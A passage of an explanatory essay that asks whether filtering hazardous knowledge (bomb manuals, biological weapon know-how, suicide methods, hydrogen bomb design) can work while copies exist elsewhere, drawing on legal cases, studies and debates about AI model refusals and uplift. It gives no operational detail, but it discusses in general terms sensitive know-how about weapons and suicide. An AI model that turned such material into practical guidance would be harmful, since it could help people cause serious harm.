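# Whether filtering can stop dangerous knowledge from spreading when it is available elsewhere

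## What is an information filter, and what would count as one working?

An information filter is any measure that keeps people from material without destroying every copy of it. Examples include a journal cutting a passage from a paper before printing it, a platform deleting a post, a search engine dropping a page from its results, an internet provider blocking a site, and an AI model declining to answer a question. Authoritarian governments rely heavily on filters, but democracies use them too. The law professor Derek Bambauer (2012) pointed to Britain, which blocked child sexual abuse images through a system called Cleanfeed, and to South Korea, which kept its residents away from sites that support the North Korean government.

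Filters are especially puzzling when they target hazardous information, meaning true information that can help someone cause serious harm, such as instructions for a weapon or details that a person could use to end their own life. Copies are often available on the open web, on servers in countries that permit them, or inside AI models that anyone can download. A filter on one source does not remove the other copies, so whether it works depends on what people do when it blocks them and on what counts as success.

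Much of the vocabulary comes from philosophy. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and either does harm itself or enables someone to do harm. The definition excludes false information. The paper sorts these hazards partly by the form in which the information travels. In a data hazard, the danger lies in specifics, such as the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. In an idea hazard, a general idea can be dangerous without specifics, because a well-prepared developer may get all the guidance he needs from the idea, or just from seeing that someone else has made it work. An attention hazard arises when someone points to an especially potent possibility, even one already in the open literature, because this shortens an adversary's search among the countless ways to do harm.

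Filters work better on data than on ideas. A host can delete a file containing a blueprint, but an idea may fit in one sentence and stay with everyone who has read it. Drawing attention to dangerous material can also increase the risk, even if the material is already public. Bostrom called this an attention hazard, and rejected as mistaken the common objection that public material can do no further harm. Filtering can create the same hazard, because an adversary who notices an attempt at concealment may infer that the hidden material is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" memoir by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

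### Five places to stop a document

A researcher can leave dangerous technical detail out of a report before publishing it, and an employer, a funder, a journal editor or (for secret work) a government may insist on this. No later filter can do as much, because at this stage one decision may cover every copy. But it doesn't affect drafts that colleagues already hold, or stop another researcher from working out the same thing independently. Withholding doesn't have to involve a ban, either. Bostrom noted that people can put less effort into discovering and spreading certain kinds of knowledge.

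Once the report is out, the owner of the server or platform that hosts it can take it down. Zittrain (2003), in *Internet Points of Control*, divided data's path into five stages: the source, the source's internet provider, the interconnected networks in the middle, the reader's internet provider, and the reader's own machine. Whoever runs the source can most directly stop distribution, and is nearly always the party most clearly responsible under the law. Deleting the report there removes that copy for every reader in the world. When a French judge ordered Yahoo in 2000 to keep French users away from auctions of Nazi goods, the company argued that it could comply only by taking the auctions down everywhere. It eventually took them down, as Kerr (2007) recounts in *Enforcing Law Online*.

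Yahoo had assets in France that a court could seize, but many sources are harder to target. Zittrain observed that individuals, unlike companies with legal departments, may do as they please until someone threatens them specifically, especially when many others are doing the same thing. If one host deletes the material, mirrors (copies of the site at other addresses) and the files that readers have saved still remain.

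A reader who does not know the report's address will probably look for it with a search engine. The company that runs the engine controls the results, under pressure from courts and governments wherever it does business. Delisting the report deletes no copies, so anyone who has the link or uses a different engine can still reach it. Kerr, summarising a book by the legal scholars Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu, wrote that users can get around limits that governments impose through search engines and payment companies, but that most will not bother.

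The next obstacle is the reader's internet service provider (ISP), which can refuse to connect its customers to a listed site. Barnes, Cooper and colleagues (2016) explain the engineering in *Technical Considerations for Internet Service Blocking and Filtering*, written for the Internet Architecture Board, a committee that advises on the internet's technical design. They distinguish the two endpoints of a connection (the reader's device and the server), the networks between them, and the lookup services that turn a site's name into a numerical address. A provider normally controls its own network and lookup service, so it can block a site at either. It doesn't control the server, so the block covers only its own customers. Governments can use the law to make providers block sites. Pennsylvania, for instance, allowed its attorney general to seek court orders requiring ISPs to block sites with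 illegal pornography. Zittrain saw this as a marked departure from earlier efforts because it did not depend on finding or frightening the publisher. The publisher, however, can often reopen under another name or in another jurisdiction.

An AI model's answer is a newer place to intervene, and an unusual one because the reader never asks for the report itself. The model may have learned the report's substance in training and be able to restate it, explain it or combine it with other material. A refusal occurs when the model declines to do this because of its training, or when a separate classifier stops the exchange. With a closed model, which people can use only through its provider's service, the provider sets the rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour, and Anthropic publishes a comparable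 "constitution" for its Claude models. Such rules are meant to separate dangerous detail from material that is merely controversial. For example, OpenAI rules out detailed instructions for building a bomb but endorses users' freedom to explore challenging subjects. With an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, run and alter, whoever holds the files has control.

When an AI model refuses to answer, the original report remains available, as do other models that learned from it. Search delisting and ISP blocking also close one route to a document without removing it, so the case for all three depends on how people behave when a route closes.

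### Three standards of success

The strictest standard is denial, which means that nobody obtains the material. A second is reduction, where fewer people obtain it than would without the filter. The third is delay, where the same people may eventually obtain it but take longer. On the same evidence, a filter can fail at denial, do well on reduction and do moderately on delay.

Kerr wrote that there is "no absolute measure of success" for a law that regulates the internet. Some laws need near-perfect compliance, but copyright law can work with modest compliance because publishers only need to sell enough to have a reason to keep producing.

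The clearest legal example of what counts as a working filter is the case of UPC Telekabel, an Austrian internet provider whose customers could reach a site that offered films without the rightholders' consent. Two film companies obtained an order requiring the provider to block the site. The provider objected, among other things, that its customers could get round any block. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *An internet service provider may be ordered to block its customers’ access* (2014), the judges required measures that prevent unauthorised access or at least make it difficult and seriously discourage users. The order could therefore stand even if UPC Telekabel was right about circumvention. This standard should be applied to weapons with care, because a film company loses only a little money on each viewer who gets past the block and can tolerate many of them.

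Engineers tend to start with a stricter standard. Barnes and colleagues hold that one must judge a block by how easy it is to circumvent. They conclude that blocking inside the network works only in fairly limited circumstances and becomes less effective as circumvention tools improve. Yet they allow that an operator might find blocking worthwhile if few enough people are willing to use such tools. Here they return to the reduction standard, although their document mostly deals with something closer to denial.

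Bambauer used the term "myth of perfection" for what he saw as a widespread confusion, in which observers note that China's censorship leaks and conclude that it cannot work. In his view they overlook the risks people run offline when they evade it, most users' limited technical skill, and the government's actual aim, which is to keep most people from forbidden content. Kerr, writing five years earlier about the same system, applied a stricter standard and said it would not achieve its goals if millions of Chinese could get round it. The two seem to disagree about what counts as working, which no further fact about the network could settle. Kerr put the number of Chinese internet users above 100 million in 2005. A filter that stopped 95 in every 100 of them would still let more than five million through, so it would fail by Kerr's standard and succeed by Bambauer's.

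Delay gets less attention than it deserves. Bostrom described a military leader who expects each discovery to leak eventually but invests in research anyway, because steady new discoveries keep the country a few steps ahead. Delay helps if someone uses the time, as when a manufacturer repairs a flaw before attackers learn of it, or if the danger passes by itself, as some suicidal crises do. Otherwise, it only postpones the harm. Kerr cautioned that one can measure success accurately only in the near term, because technology, law and habits keep changing, and that limit applies to every standard.

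### Friction and the next-best source

Filters that leave copies in place work through friction, which is the time, skill, money or risk they add to finding the material. *Cyberspace Sovereignty*, an early article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, argued that states cannot regulate content perfectly but can deter most users by adding enough friction. The political scientist Margaret Roberts has since developed the idea in her work on China. She told Henry Farrell in *China is weaponizing online distraction* that internet users are mostly impatient, so small differences in convenience can have large effects on what they read, and rearranging search results may be enough to change it.

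Roberts's evidence concerns the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign sites. Relatively few people get past it with a VPN, a virtual private network that hides a user's location by routing traffic through another place. Stanford APARC's *China’s Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts* attributes this more to inconvenience than to fear, since most people don't find the banned material worth the trouble. VPN users are mostly 35 or younger and tend to have degrees, speak English and follow international politics.

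This suggests a division between casual seekers, who give up when access becomes harder, and determined seekers, who keep looking. The division depends on motive as well as skill. Most of the people Roberts studied in China wanted news or entertainment, so the evidence is a weak guide to how someone planning to attack others would behave. That person has a stronger reason to persist than someone with a passing curiosity about politics.

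When a filter stops a determined seeker, he turns to the next-best source, such as another site, search engine or AI model, a library, or an acquaintance. This is called displacement. Publishers do it too when a host refuses them and they move to one that accepts them. The filter's effect on a determined seeker depends on uplift, which is how much better he would do with the blocked source than with the next-best one.

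Research on AI models calls the same idea marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) proposes six steps for judging how much an openly released general-purpose model adds to a danger. An analyst identifies the threat, assesses the risk and the defences that exist without the model, looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily society could defend against it, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) argues that an AI model people use to look things up should be compared with the web search they already have.

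### A simple model of harm avoided

Take a group of N people who seek a piece of hazardous information. Each has a chance p of causing harm if he gets it. With no filter, the expected number of harms (the average over many repetitions) is N × p. Now add a filter that pushes each seeker to the next-best source with chance b, and let q be the chance that he causes harm from there. A share b of the group now carries the risk q, and the remaining share, 1 − b, gets the material anyway and carries the risk p. Expected harm falls to N × [(1 − b) × p + b × q]. Subtract this from N × p and most of the terms cancel:

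harm avoided = N × b × (p − q)

The difference p − q is the uplift. The calculation should also include people who give up altogether, who lower the group's average q because they turn to no other source.

If the same material is equally easy to get elsewhere, q equals p and the filter achieves nothing, however many people it stops. In that case, the complaint that filtering is pointless when copies exist is correct. But the next-best source must be as good in practice for these particular seekers, and the mere existence of a copy does not establish that. OpenAI's first Model Spec came close to making this condition a rule. Its list of rules, reproduced in the forum post *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, included "Don't provide information hazards". Under that heading, in the wording that The Verge Today carried, the model was by default to supply information that is "generally easy to find online".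 This is a looser test than equal usefulness, because a novice may be unable to follow a page that is easy to find.

The following figures are invented, and serve only to show how the formula behaves.

| Group | N | b | p | q | Expected harms without the filter | Harms avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual seekers | 1,000 | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 20 | 12 |
| Determined seekers | 10 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.29 | 3 | 0.01 |

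Across both groups, the filter prevents 12.01 of 23 expected harms, slightly more than half. Nearly all of the reduction is among casual seekers. Among determined seekers, expected harm falls only from 3 to 2.99, because the filter seldom stops them and they do almost as well when it does.

Whether this is a good filter depends on what a "harm" is. If every harm is one death, the filter saves about twelve lives, and few people would call it useless. But if each casual success kills one person and each determined success kills 5,000, expected deaths without the filter are 15,020, and the filter prevents 62 of them, well under 1 per cent. The large share of seekers it turns away is then little reassurance to anyone who wants protection from mass-casualty attacks. Yet 50 of the 62 prevented deaths would have been caused by the determined group, on which the filter seemed to have no effect. When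 a single success is catastrophic, a tiny reduction in its chance can outweigh everything the filter does to casual seekers, but researchers would also find that reduction the hardest effect to detect.

The formula holds N fixed, but publicity about a filter may raise it by bringing in people who would never have looked. In the invented example, each casual seeker still carries a risk of 0.008 with the filter in place, so 1,500 newcomers of the same sort would cancel the 12 harms avoided. A sudden and visible block can also lower b. Roberts found that when China cut off Instagram in September 2014, many ordinary users downloaded VPNs to get it back and then explored banned political sites. Finally, q can exceed p, for example if a filter drives people from a moderated forum to an unmoderated one, and the sum is then negative.

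The formula also leaves out how much a filter hinders legitimate users. In the Telekabel case, the European judges also required that a provider's measures not unnecessarily deprive users of lawful access to information. A filter that halves expected harm may still not be worth using if it also stops physicians, defenders and historians from doing their work.

All four quantities are hard to observe, and analysts often neglect q. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that a model adds minimal risk if it merely repeats what is readily available elsewhere, but finds that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with such baselines. An evaluation without a baseline may show that a model can help with something dangerous, which is evidence about p, without showing whether the model provides any uplift. Studies of ISP blocking provide some evidence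 about b, and trials that compare novices using AI with novices using a search engine provide some about p − q. It is easy to overestimate p, because a document can be accurate and complete and still fail to convey tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain by doing something or watching someone else do it.

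## How much does written information contribute to doing harm?

Someone who sets out to hurt other people needs instructions, materials, equipment, practical skill and the will to go through with it. A filter removes only the instructions, so its effect depends on how much of the task they covered and how hard the person finds the rest.

One can see this by splitting p, the chance that a person causes harm once he has the material, into two parts. Let k be the chance that he works out what to do, and r the chance that he then manages everything else, so that p = k × r. Suppose the next-best source gives him only a chance k′ of working it out, while r stays the same. The uplift is then

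p − q = (k − k′) × r

Filtering reduces the risk of harm more when the steps that remain after getting the knowledge are easy. In an invented example, an attacker's chance of getting the knowledge he needs is 0.9 with the better source (k) and 0.5 without it (k′). If his chance of completing the remaining steps (r) is 0.8, losing the better source cuts his chance of causing harm by 32 percentage points. If r is 0.01, the cut is 0.4 percentage points, one-eightieth as large.

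In practice r is not fixed. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which presents questions for measuring hazardous knowledge in AI models, responds to the objection that materials and equipment are the "true" bottleneck in making a biological weapon. It argues that some knowledge helps a person get around shortages of both. This means r rises with k. The shortages may also ease as laboratories automate and outsource more of their work.

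Practical skill is the hardest part of r to determine, since some of it is tacit knowledge. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in the 1960s that science relies on explicit methods and also on know-how that people pass on through tradition and practice. A recipe leaves out such know-how, often because the writer didn't notice using it.

Intent matters just as much, and written information can't fully supply it. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. The deadliest in modern US history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. Most of the people who could do the most harm don't want to, so a filter on biological knowledge matters mainly for the few who want to cause harm but lack the knowledge.

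### The 1997 report on bomb-making instructions

Within hours of the Oklahoma City bombing in April 1995, someone posted directions for a similar bomb on the internet, according to a news article that a Justice Department official cited to the Senate. Congress later had the US Attorney General study how available such instructions were, whether criminals used them, and what could legally be done about them.

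The US Department of Justice (1997) found that bomb-making information was widely available. A cursory search of the Library of Congress found at least 50 publications substantially devoted to the subject. The FBI's explosives unit held about 48 more from the underground press, all easy to buy. On a single website, one member of the study committee found the titles of more than 110 texts, each ready to print. Some of the useful material came from manuals that armies, farmers and engineers need for lawful work.

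The evidence that bombers used published instructions is weaker. Investigators often found manuals in the homes of people who had built or planned bombs, and the department treated possession as strong circumstantial evidence that they had relied on them. Between 1985 and June 1996, in at least 30 bombings and four attempted bombings, federal investigators recovered literature that suspects had taken from the internet. In one Kansas case, a suspect admitted copying a device from a popular magazine's account of an earlier murder, which is better evidence than possession because it connects a text to a particular bomb.

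None of this shows how many of the bombings would have happened without the texts. A bomber who owned one manual could probably have found another, and the investigators had no comparison group of would-be bombers who had found no manual. The FBI counted almost four times as many bombing incidents in 1994 as in 1984, but the department acknowledged that it had no data on what share of the increase, if any, came from the spread of instructions. Based on investigators' experience, it still expected published instructions to play a significant role in future attacks.

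The department knew of about 117 threats made since 1970 to set off a nuclear device. About half included sketches or phrases from public sources, including thrillers. It knew of nobody who had used published information to build a device with a nuclear yield. Public information had helped people make threats, but evidently not carry them out.

The department also saw firm constitutional limits on filtering. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government may punish people for advocating crime only if they intend to bring about imminent lawless action and are likely to succeed. A manual on general sale will hardly ever meet that test. The Constitution separately protects instructions as truthful information that the publisher obtained lawfully. In *The Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), the Supreme Court rejected the claim that punishing publication serves a meaningful public interest once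 the same facts are public. The department reasoned that Congress would never ban encyclopedias and industrial handbooks, so equivalent information would always remain available and a ban on manuals would almost certainly fail. American law therefore gives weight to the objection that filtering is pointless when copies exist elsewhere.

Availability doesn't matter, though, when someone provides information to help commit a crime. In the department's example, an architecture professor may show students a bank's blueprint, but a person who gives it to robbers to help them rob the bank becomes an accomplice, even if he found it at city hall.

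Congress built the new offence on that distinction. Senator Dianne Feinstein first proposed it in 1995, and the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) traces it through three Congresses to enactment in 1999. Under 18 U.S.C. § 842(p), it is a crime to teach or distribute information on making or using explosives, destructive devices or weapons of mass destruction if the offender intends someone to use it for a federal crime of violence, or knows that a particular recipient intends to do so. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison.

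The statute does little to filter information. It doesn't remove books from libraries, and it doesn't apply to a publisher who merely suspects that some unknown reader will misuse a book. But proof of intent can change the outcome. In 1997 a federal appeals court denied First Amendment protection to the publisher of a manual on contract killing after the publisher conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it meant to assist criminals.

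### Why a manual is seldom enough

Michael Kenney, who studies how militants learn, doubted that readers of such manuals could do much with them. His *Beyond the Internet* (2010) challenged the common view that terrorists could train online without camps or practical experience. His account for the US National Institute of Justice, *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (2010), draws on five months of fieldwork in Britain and Spain, where he interviewed militants, police officers and intelligence analysts.

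Kenney used two Greek words to distinguish kinds of knowledge. *Techne* is abstract technical knowledge that is the same everywhere and that an author can set out in small, explicit steps. *Mētis* is practical knowledge that comes from doing a thing repeatedly in a particular place. He contrasted the doctors behind the failed car bombings in London and Glasgow in 2007 with the petty criminals who bombed London's transport system in 2005, in attacks that left 56 people dead. The doctors had far more formal education but lacked bomb-making skill.

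Would-be terrorists must also practise to become competent, which risks exposing them to neighbours and police in a way that reading doesn't. Some trainers let recruits fire a weapon or set off a device only on the last day, which keeps the group hidden but leaves its members unskilled. Kenney argued that alert officers can spot the mistakes unskilled people make.

Kenney's *mētis* is a broad category that includes a steady hand, fluent Spanish, knowledge of how to rent a flat in California, and a drug dealer's contacts. The Madrid train bombers of 2004 got their explosives through a former miner, which involved access to materials as much as skill. Kenney's cases are therefore good evidence that a manual is not enough, but weaker evidence that nobody can learn the technical steps from one. They also concern Islamist militants of the 2000s, many of whom had access to training camps and so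 had less need to teach themselves.

Even groups with money and trained staff have struggled to make biological weapons work. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had earlier spent years on biological weapons. *The AI bioweapon risk isn't jailbreaks* (Sørensen, 2026) summarises the most detailed reconstruction, led by former US Navy Secretary Richard Danzig, which found at least six attempted biological attacks between 1990 and 1995. All of them failed, because of problems at several stages of the work, although the cult had laboratories and members with science degrees. Islamic State later put hundreds of people and more than ten million dollars a year into chemical and biological weapons. It carried out dozens of chemical attacks but, as far as the record shows, never had a usable biological weapon.

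Aum lacked skill, but secrecy also hampered its work. Its leaders repeatedly feared that the police were about to arrive, and each time they interrupted the work and destroyed equipment. An outsider can't easily tell how much of the failure came from missing tacit knowledge and how much from working in secret.

The delays in the Soviet anthrax programme are unusually clear evidence of what written instructions leave out, because the production plant had the documents, materials, equipment and intent, as well as a state behind it. A Russian institute designed the weapon and sent extensive protocols and samples to the plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. As Ben Ouagrham-Gormley recounts in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, the staff there could not make the weapon until some of the designers came to work beside them. Adapting the process to local equipment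 and conditions took three more years of experiments, production took five years in all, and the finished weapon differed from the original.

She argues that individuals hold some of this knowledge without realising it, teams hold some that no single member has, and organisations hold more in their habits. When a team disperses, its shared knowledge tends to disappear. But the plant at Stepnogorsk was trying to produce a military weapon on an industrial scale. A group content with something cruder and smaller might need much less of this knowledge, and the Soviet case can't show how much less.

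### The case that tacit knowledge is overrated

Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of RAND, an American research institute, make the most direct challenge in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025). They argue that safety assessments of AI models create false security by treating tacit knowledge as a barrier. They break technical projects down into "elements of success", such as acquiring materials and carrying out procedures, and ask whether a language model can put each into words. They discussed a virology test case with three AI models from 2024, judged the models' guidance accurate, and concluded that such models could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon.

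Part of the dispute is over what counts as tacit knowledge. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary on the RAND paper, explains that Brent and McKelvey count knowledge as tacit only if people cannot easily articulate it, so a trick of the trade is no longer tacit once a model has described it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects that this covers only know-how that is easily put into words. A correct description also may not enable the reader to do what it describes, as with instructions for swimming. The RAND dialogues tested the descriptions, and nobody carried out the work. Models have since become much stronger, so good descriptions are easier to get, but it is still unclear what a novice can do with them. Laboratory trials with AI address that question directly.

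Brent and McKelvey's main human example is Anders Behring Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway on 22 July 2011. He had no scientific training, taught himself from the internet, and built a large bomb that killed eight people in Oslo. They assert that the chemistry he described is easily more complex than the laboratory manipulations used with animal viruses. They reason that if one untrained man could manage that chemistry, a lack of apprenticeship will not reliably stop others from working with viruses.

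The evidence at Breivik's trial supports part of this. Jacob Aasland Ravndal attended the hearings and drew on them in a profile for the Combating Terrorism Center at the US military academy. Breivik said he had collected more than 600 bomb-making manuals, though he tended to exaggerate numbers. He said none of the recipes would work. Some called for illegal materials that he thought too risky to obtain, and the others relied on a commercial product that European authorities had since made less suitable for bombs. He had to combine recipes and experiment until he found something that worked.

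So he did need practical knowledge, and he got it by trial and error, without a teacher. This is evidence against the view that a training camp or a mentor is indispensable. It gives less support to the claim that written information is enough, because the written information had failed him. Learning this way was also slow and expensive. He finished only one of the three bombs he had planned, missed two intended dates in April 2011 because the bomb was not ready, and used up his savings before borrowing on 11 credit cards.

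Because he made only one bomb, he chose a shooting as his second attack, and it killed 69 people. A control on materials had made the bombing harder, but he switched to a weapon that required far less technical knowledge and was far deadlier than the bomb. An attacker facing a control can switch to another kind of attack, as well as to another source of information.

Norway's security service had also received a tip that he was buying chemicals, but did not get round to examining it before the attack, according to Reuters' *Commission on attacks says authorities failed the people on Utoeya*. Kenney's point about exposure therefore held even for a man who worked alone, but exposure only helps prevent an attack if somebody follows it up.

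We can also learn little from one success about how often people succeed. Brent and McKelvey chose Breivik because he succeeded, and nobody knows how many others downloaded similar files and gave up or injured themselves. The success rate is what matters for ordinary crime, but a single example carries more weight when an attack could kill thousands, because it shows that the chance of success is not zero.

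The bigger weakness is that a bomb-maker's success is poor evidence that a novice could do the biological equivalent, regardless of how the two procedures compare on paper. Aum and Islamic State both succeeded with chemical weapons and failed with biological ones, despite having the same people and money for each. Living material is sensitive to small changes in handling, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley notes that contamination at times defeated even the American and Soviet programmes. But Aum failed three decades ago, when its members couldn't order as much ready-made from suppliers as a laboratory can today.

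Brent and McKelvey are more persuasive about what an AI model adds to a manual. When something goes wrong, a model can suggest what to try next, which a printed recipe can't do. Much of Breivik's effort went into this kind of problem. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center likewise expects AI to substitute for some knowledge that was previously tacit. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that a novice can't tell when the advice is wrong, and that an expert must still check it in the laboratory. If she is right, the help goes mostly to people with some training. In June 2026, Denmark's national assessment of biological threats, which Sørensen summarises, similarly concluded that the advantage was limited for people with no professional background and significant for competent ones.

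Even the best advice is only one part of what an attacker needs. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that publicly available language models did not meaningfully increase the risk of a biological attack over internet access alone. That conclusion applied to the models of 2024, but the paper also observed that no harm can occur until someone physically tests and releases a biological agent, which doesn't depend on how good the models are.

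### When information is nearly sufficient

Almost none of the obstacles to making weapons apply to suicide. It requires no team, no industrial process and no rehearsal that might attract the police. For someone already in crisis, a short piece of information may be close to all that is missing, so r, as defined above, can be high. Suicidal intent, however, is often temporary.

A 1991 how-to book for people with terminal illnesses recommended two methods of suicide and sold more than 500,000 copies within six months. Marzuk, Tardiff and colleagues (1993) compared suicides in New York City before and after its publication. Suicides by one of the recommended methods rose substantially, but suicides by other methods and the city's overall suicide rate did not change significantly.

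A national study in the *American Journal of Psychiatry* (1994) compared the whole of 1991 with 1990 and reported these counts, given here without naming the methods:

| Recommended method | Deaths in 1990 | Deaths in 1991 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | 334 | 437 | +103 (30.8%) |
| Method 2 | 3,143 | 3,314 | +171 (5.4%) |

The researchers found no change in the number of deaths by each of the other methods.

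The difference in the first row is unlikely to be random variation. If deaths occur independently, the difference between two yearly counts of this size typically varies by about 28 (one standard deviation), and the observed difference of 103 is nearly four times that. In the second row the standard deviation is about 80, so the rise of 171 is only about twice that and much less conclusive.

It is less clear whether the book increased the total number of suicides. In New York the total apparently did not rise, which suggests that some people changed method and would have died anyway. But this is weak evidence, because the extra deaths were few compared with all suicides, and ordinary yearly variation in one city could easily hide a small rise. The national counts suggest an increase, since deaths by the recommended methods rose by a combined 274 and no other method showed a matching fall.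 However, a fall of 274 spread over several common methods would also be hard to detect.

Both studies compare populations before and after a single event, so they cannot show that the people who died had read the book, or separate its influence from that of the news coverage around it. Medical examiners who had heard of the book may also have recognised one of its methods more often. The national comparison counts all deaths in 1991, including those before publication. If the book caused all 274 additional deaths, that would be roughly one for every 1,800 copies sold in those six months, a very small risk per reader spread across a very large readership.

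Filtering may still be useful despite the New York result. When a method becomes more popular, total deaths stay the same only if the people who switch to it would have died by some other means. If publicity moves people from a less lethal method to a more lethal one, deaths rise even though attempts do not, and a filter that prevents the move saves lives. Neither study measured attempts, so they don't show how often this happens.

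### Which knowledge leaves a filter the most to do

Filtering helps most when a small amount of information is enough to complete the task and the person seeking it may soon stop wanting it. Details of suicide methods fit this description best. Many of the people looking for them are in a crisis that may pass, so even a few hours' delay can matter, though it would make no difference to someone who has spent a year buying materials. This is why a forum that supplies such details, like the one the British regulator Ofcom investigated, is a more promising target for filtering than another copy of a bomb manual.

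For weapons, the best candidates for filtering are the details that manuals leave out, such as how to diagnose a failed step or adapt a procedure to different equipment. These details are written down less often than the basic recipe, so the next-best source is likely to be worse. They also replace some of the practice that would otherwise take time and attract attention. They help people who already have some skill and a laboratory the most, because r is already fairly high for those people. But researchers with lawful purposes ask for the same help every day, and a filter cannot easily tell the two groups apart.

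A filter can achieve much less against general recipes that dozens of books repeat, since removing one copy hardly changes k. It also cannot block the knowledge that the Stepnogorsk staff lacked, because nobody had written it down. Governments can hinder the spread of such unwritten knowledge only by other means, such as export controls, inspections and watching for the recruitment of experienced scientists.

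## Can hazardous knowledge be withheld, or withdrawn after publication?

Written knowledge can spread despite a restriction, either because someone who has it passes it on or because an outsider works it out independently. The chance of withholding it therefore depends heavily on how many people already had it, or could work it out, when the restriction began.

Suppose that n people hold a secret and each has a chance l of leaking it in a given year. Outside, m capable groups each have a chance d of discovering it for themselves. If all these events are independent, the chance that the secret survives the year is

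(1 − l)^n × (1 − d)^m

Suppose, for illustration, that 20 people hold a secret and each has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it in any year, while five outside groups each have a 10 per cent chance per year of discovering it. The secret then has a 48 per cent chance of lasting one year and a 5 per cent chance of lasting four. If 100,000 people hold it, its chance of lasting one year is below 1 in 20,000, even if each is a hundred times less likely to leak it than each of the original 20.

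A leak can make the material available to everyone, whereas a rediscovery is at first known only to the group that made it, which may not intend harm. Real leaks are also not independent, because a public fight over a secret can prompt many people to look for it at once.

### The hydrogen bomb article

Such a fight broke out in 1979, when five countries already had hydrogen bombs. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, believed that secrecy about the weapon kept the public out of decisions about it. He pieced together an account of the design from unclassified reading, interviews and tours of weapons plants for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin. According to *The H-Bomb Case*, officials offered to rewrite the article without the parts they considered secret, but the magazine refused. The government then went to court. On 9 March, the federal judge Robert Warren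 heard both parties and temporarily barred publication, as he recorded in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979).

Witnesses on both sides accepted that Morland's account was accurate. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, the government's experts feared that the article could help others build the weapon, while the magazine's experts replied that scientists already knew the information and could find it in public sources. In one affidavit from the magazine's archive, *THE UNITED STATES VS. THE PROGRESSIVE*, a witness located the basic "secret" in eleven lines of the manuscript. In Bostrom's terms, the secret was closer to an idea hazard than a data hazard. Experts for the defence thought that many competent scientists, in America or abroad, could work out the same idea from public documents.

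Warren granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March. He worried that the article might help a medium-sized country develop a hydrogen bomb faster by steering it past dead ends, though he did not think anyone could build one in a basement from a magazine article. According to *United States v. Progressive Inc*, an encyclopedia entry from Middle Tennessee State University, he acknowledged that wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe its First Amendment rights, but wrongly ruling against the government could lead to "thermonuclear annihilation for us all". This comparison favours an injunction only if the injunction can keep the idea from the countries that would use it.

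Events soon made that doubtful. A researcher working for the American Civil Liberties Union found a report with related secrets on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, where officials had declassified it by mistake. The government removed the report and argued that its mistake had not made the contents public. According to a Macmillan textbook on the media, other publications, including the *Milwaukee Sentinel* and *Scientific American*, ran their own articles related to the bomb, drawing largely on public material. Charles Hansen, a Californian programmer interested in nuclear weapons, then wrote his own account in a long letter to a US senator and sent copies to newspapers. A small Madison paper printed the letter on 16 September, and the government gave up its case the next day. The courts lifted the ban after six months and nineteen days, and *The Progressive* ran Morland's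 article in November.

The injunction delayed publication by about half a year and bound only one magazine. It also created an attention hazard, because by suing, the government confirmed that Morland had got something important right. He was an outsider who could easily have got the design wrong, and without the lawsuit, readers of his article would have had no way to tell.

No obvious harm followed from publication in 1979. India announced a hydrogen bomb test in 1998, though some outside experts doubt the claim, and North Korea announced one in 2017. Both countries had large weapons programmes and trained physicists, so a magazine article is unlikely to have helped either much.

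### What two physicists worked out from a library

An earlier experiment had partly tested the claim that competent scientists could derive such ideas for themselves. In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began the Nth Country Experiment, named after whichever country would be next to get the bomb. It hired two physicists with new doctorates, no experience of weapons and no access to secrets, and a third later replaced one of them. They were to use only published literature to design a fission bomb of military value, the simpler kind of nuclear weapon that the United States had used in 1945.

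The designers could not run experiments, so the laboratory simulated them. The designers wrote down exactly what they wanted to test, and experienced weapons scientists worked out what would have happened and sent back the result. The team judged the easier of the two basic designs too simple to prove anything, and chose the harder one. By 1967, after about three person-years of work, they had a design that the laboratory's experts considered workable.

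Even in the 1960s, then, the design was not much of an obstacle for a government that wanted a bomb. In the terms used earlier, k was already high for anyone who could hire two good physicists, but r was still very low, because the team built nothing and never had to obtain nuclear material. Controls on that material could still achieve a great deal after secrecy about the basic design had stopped mattering.

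The experiment probably made rediscovery look a little too easy. The designers were given reliable test results, whereas a real team would have had to run the tests itself and would sometimes have got them wrong. There was also only one team, so we can't tell from its success what share of similar teams would have managed it. And designing a fission bomb is a different problem from designing the hydrogen bomb described in Morland's article, although five countries had solved that one too by 1979.

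### The printable gun

Morland's readers would have needed a national weapons programme to use what he wrote. A file for a 3D printer takes less skill to use, because the printer does some of the work a skilled person would otherwise do. In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group led by Cody Wilson, posted files for a plastic pistol that people could make largely on such a printer. Users downloaded them more than 100,000 times in two days.

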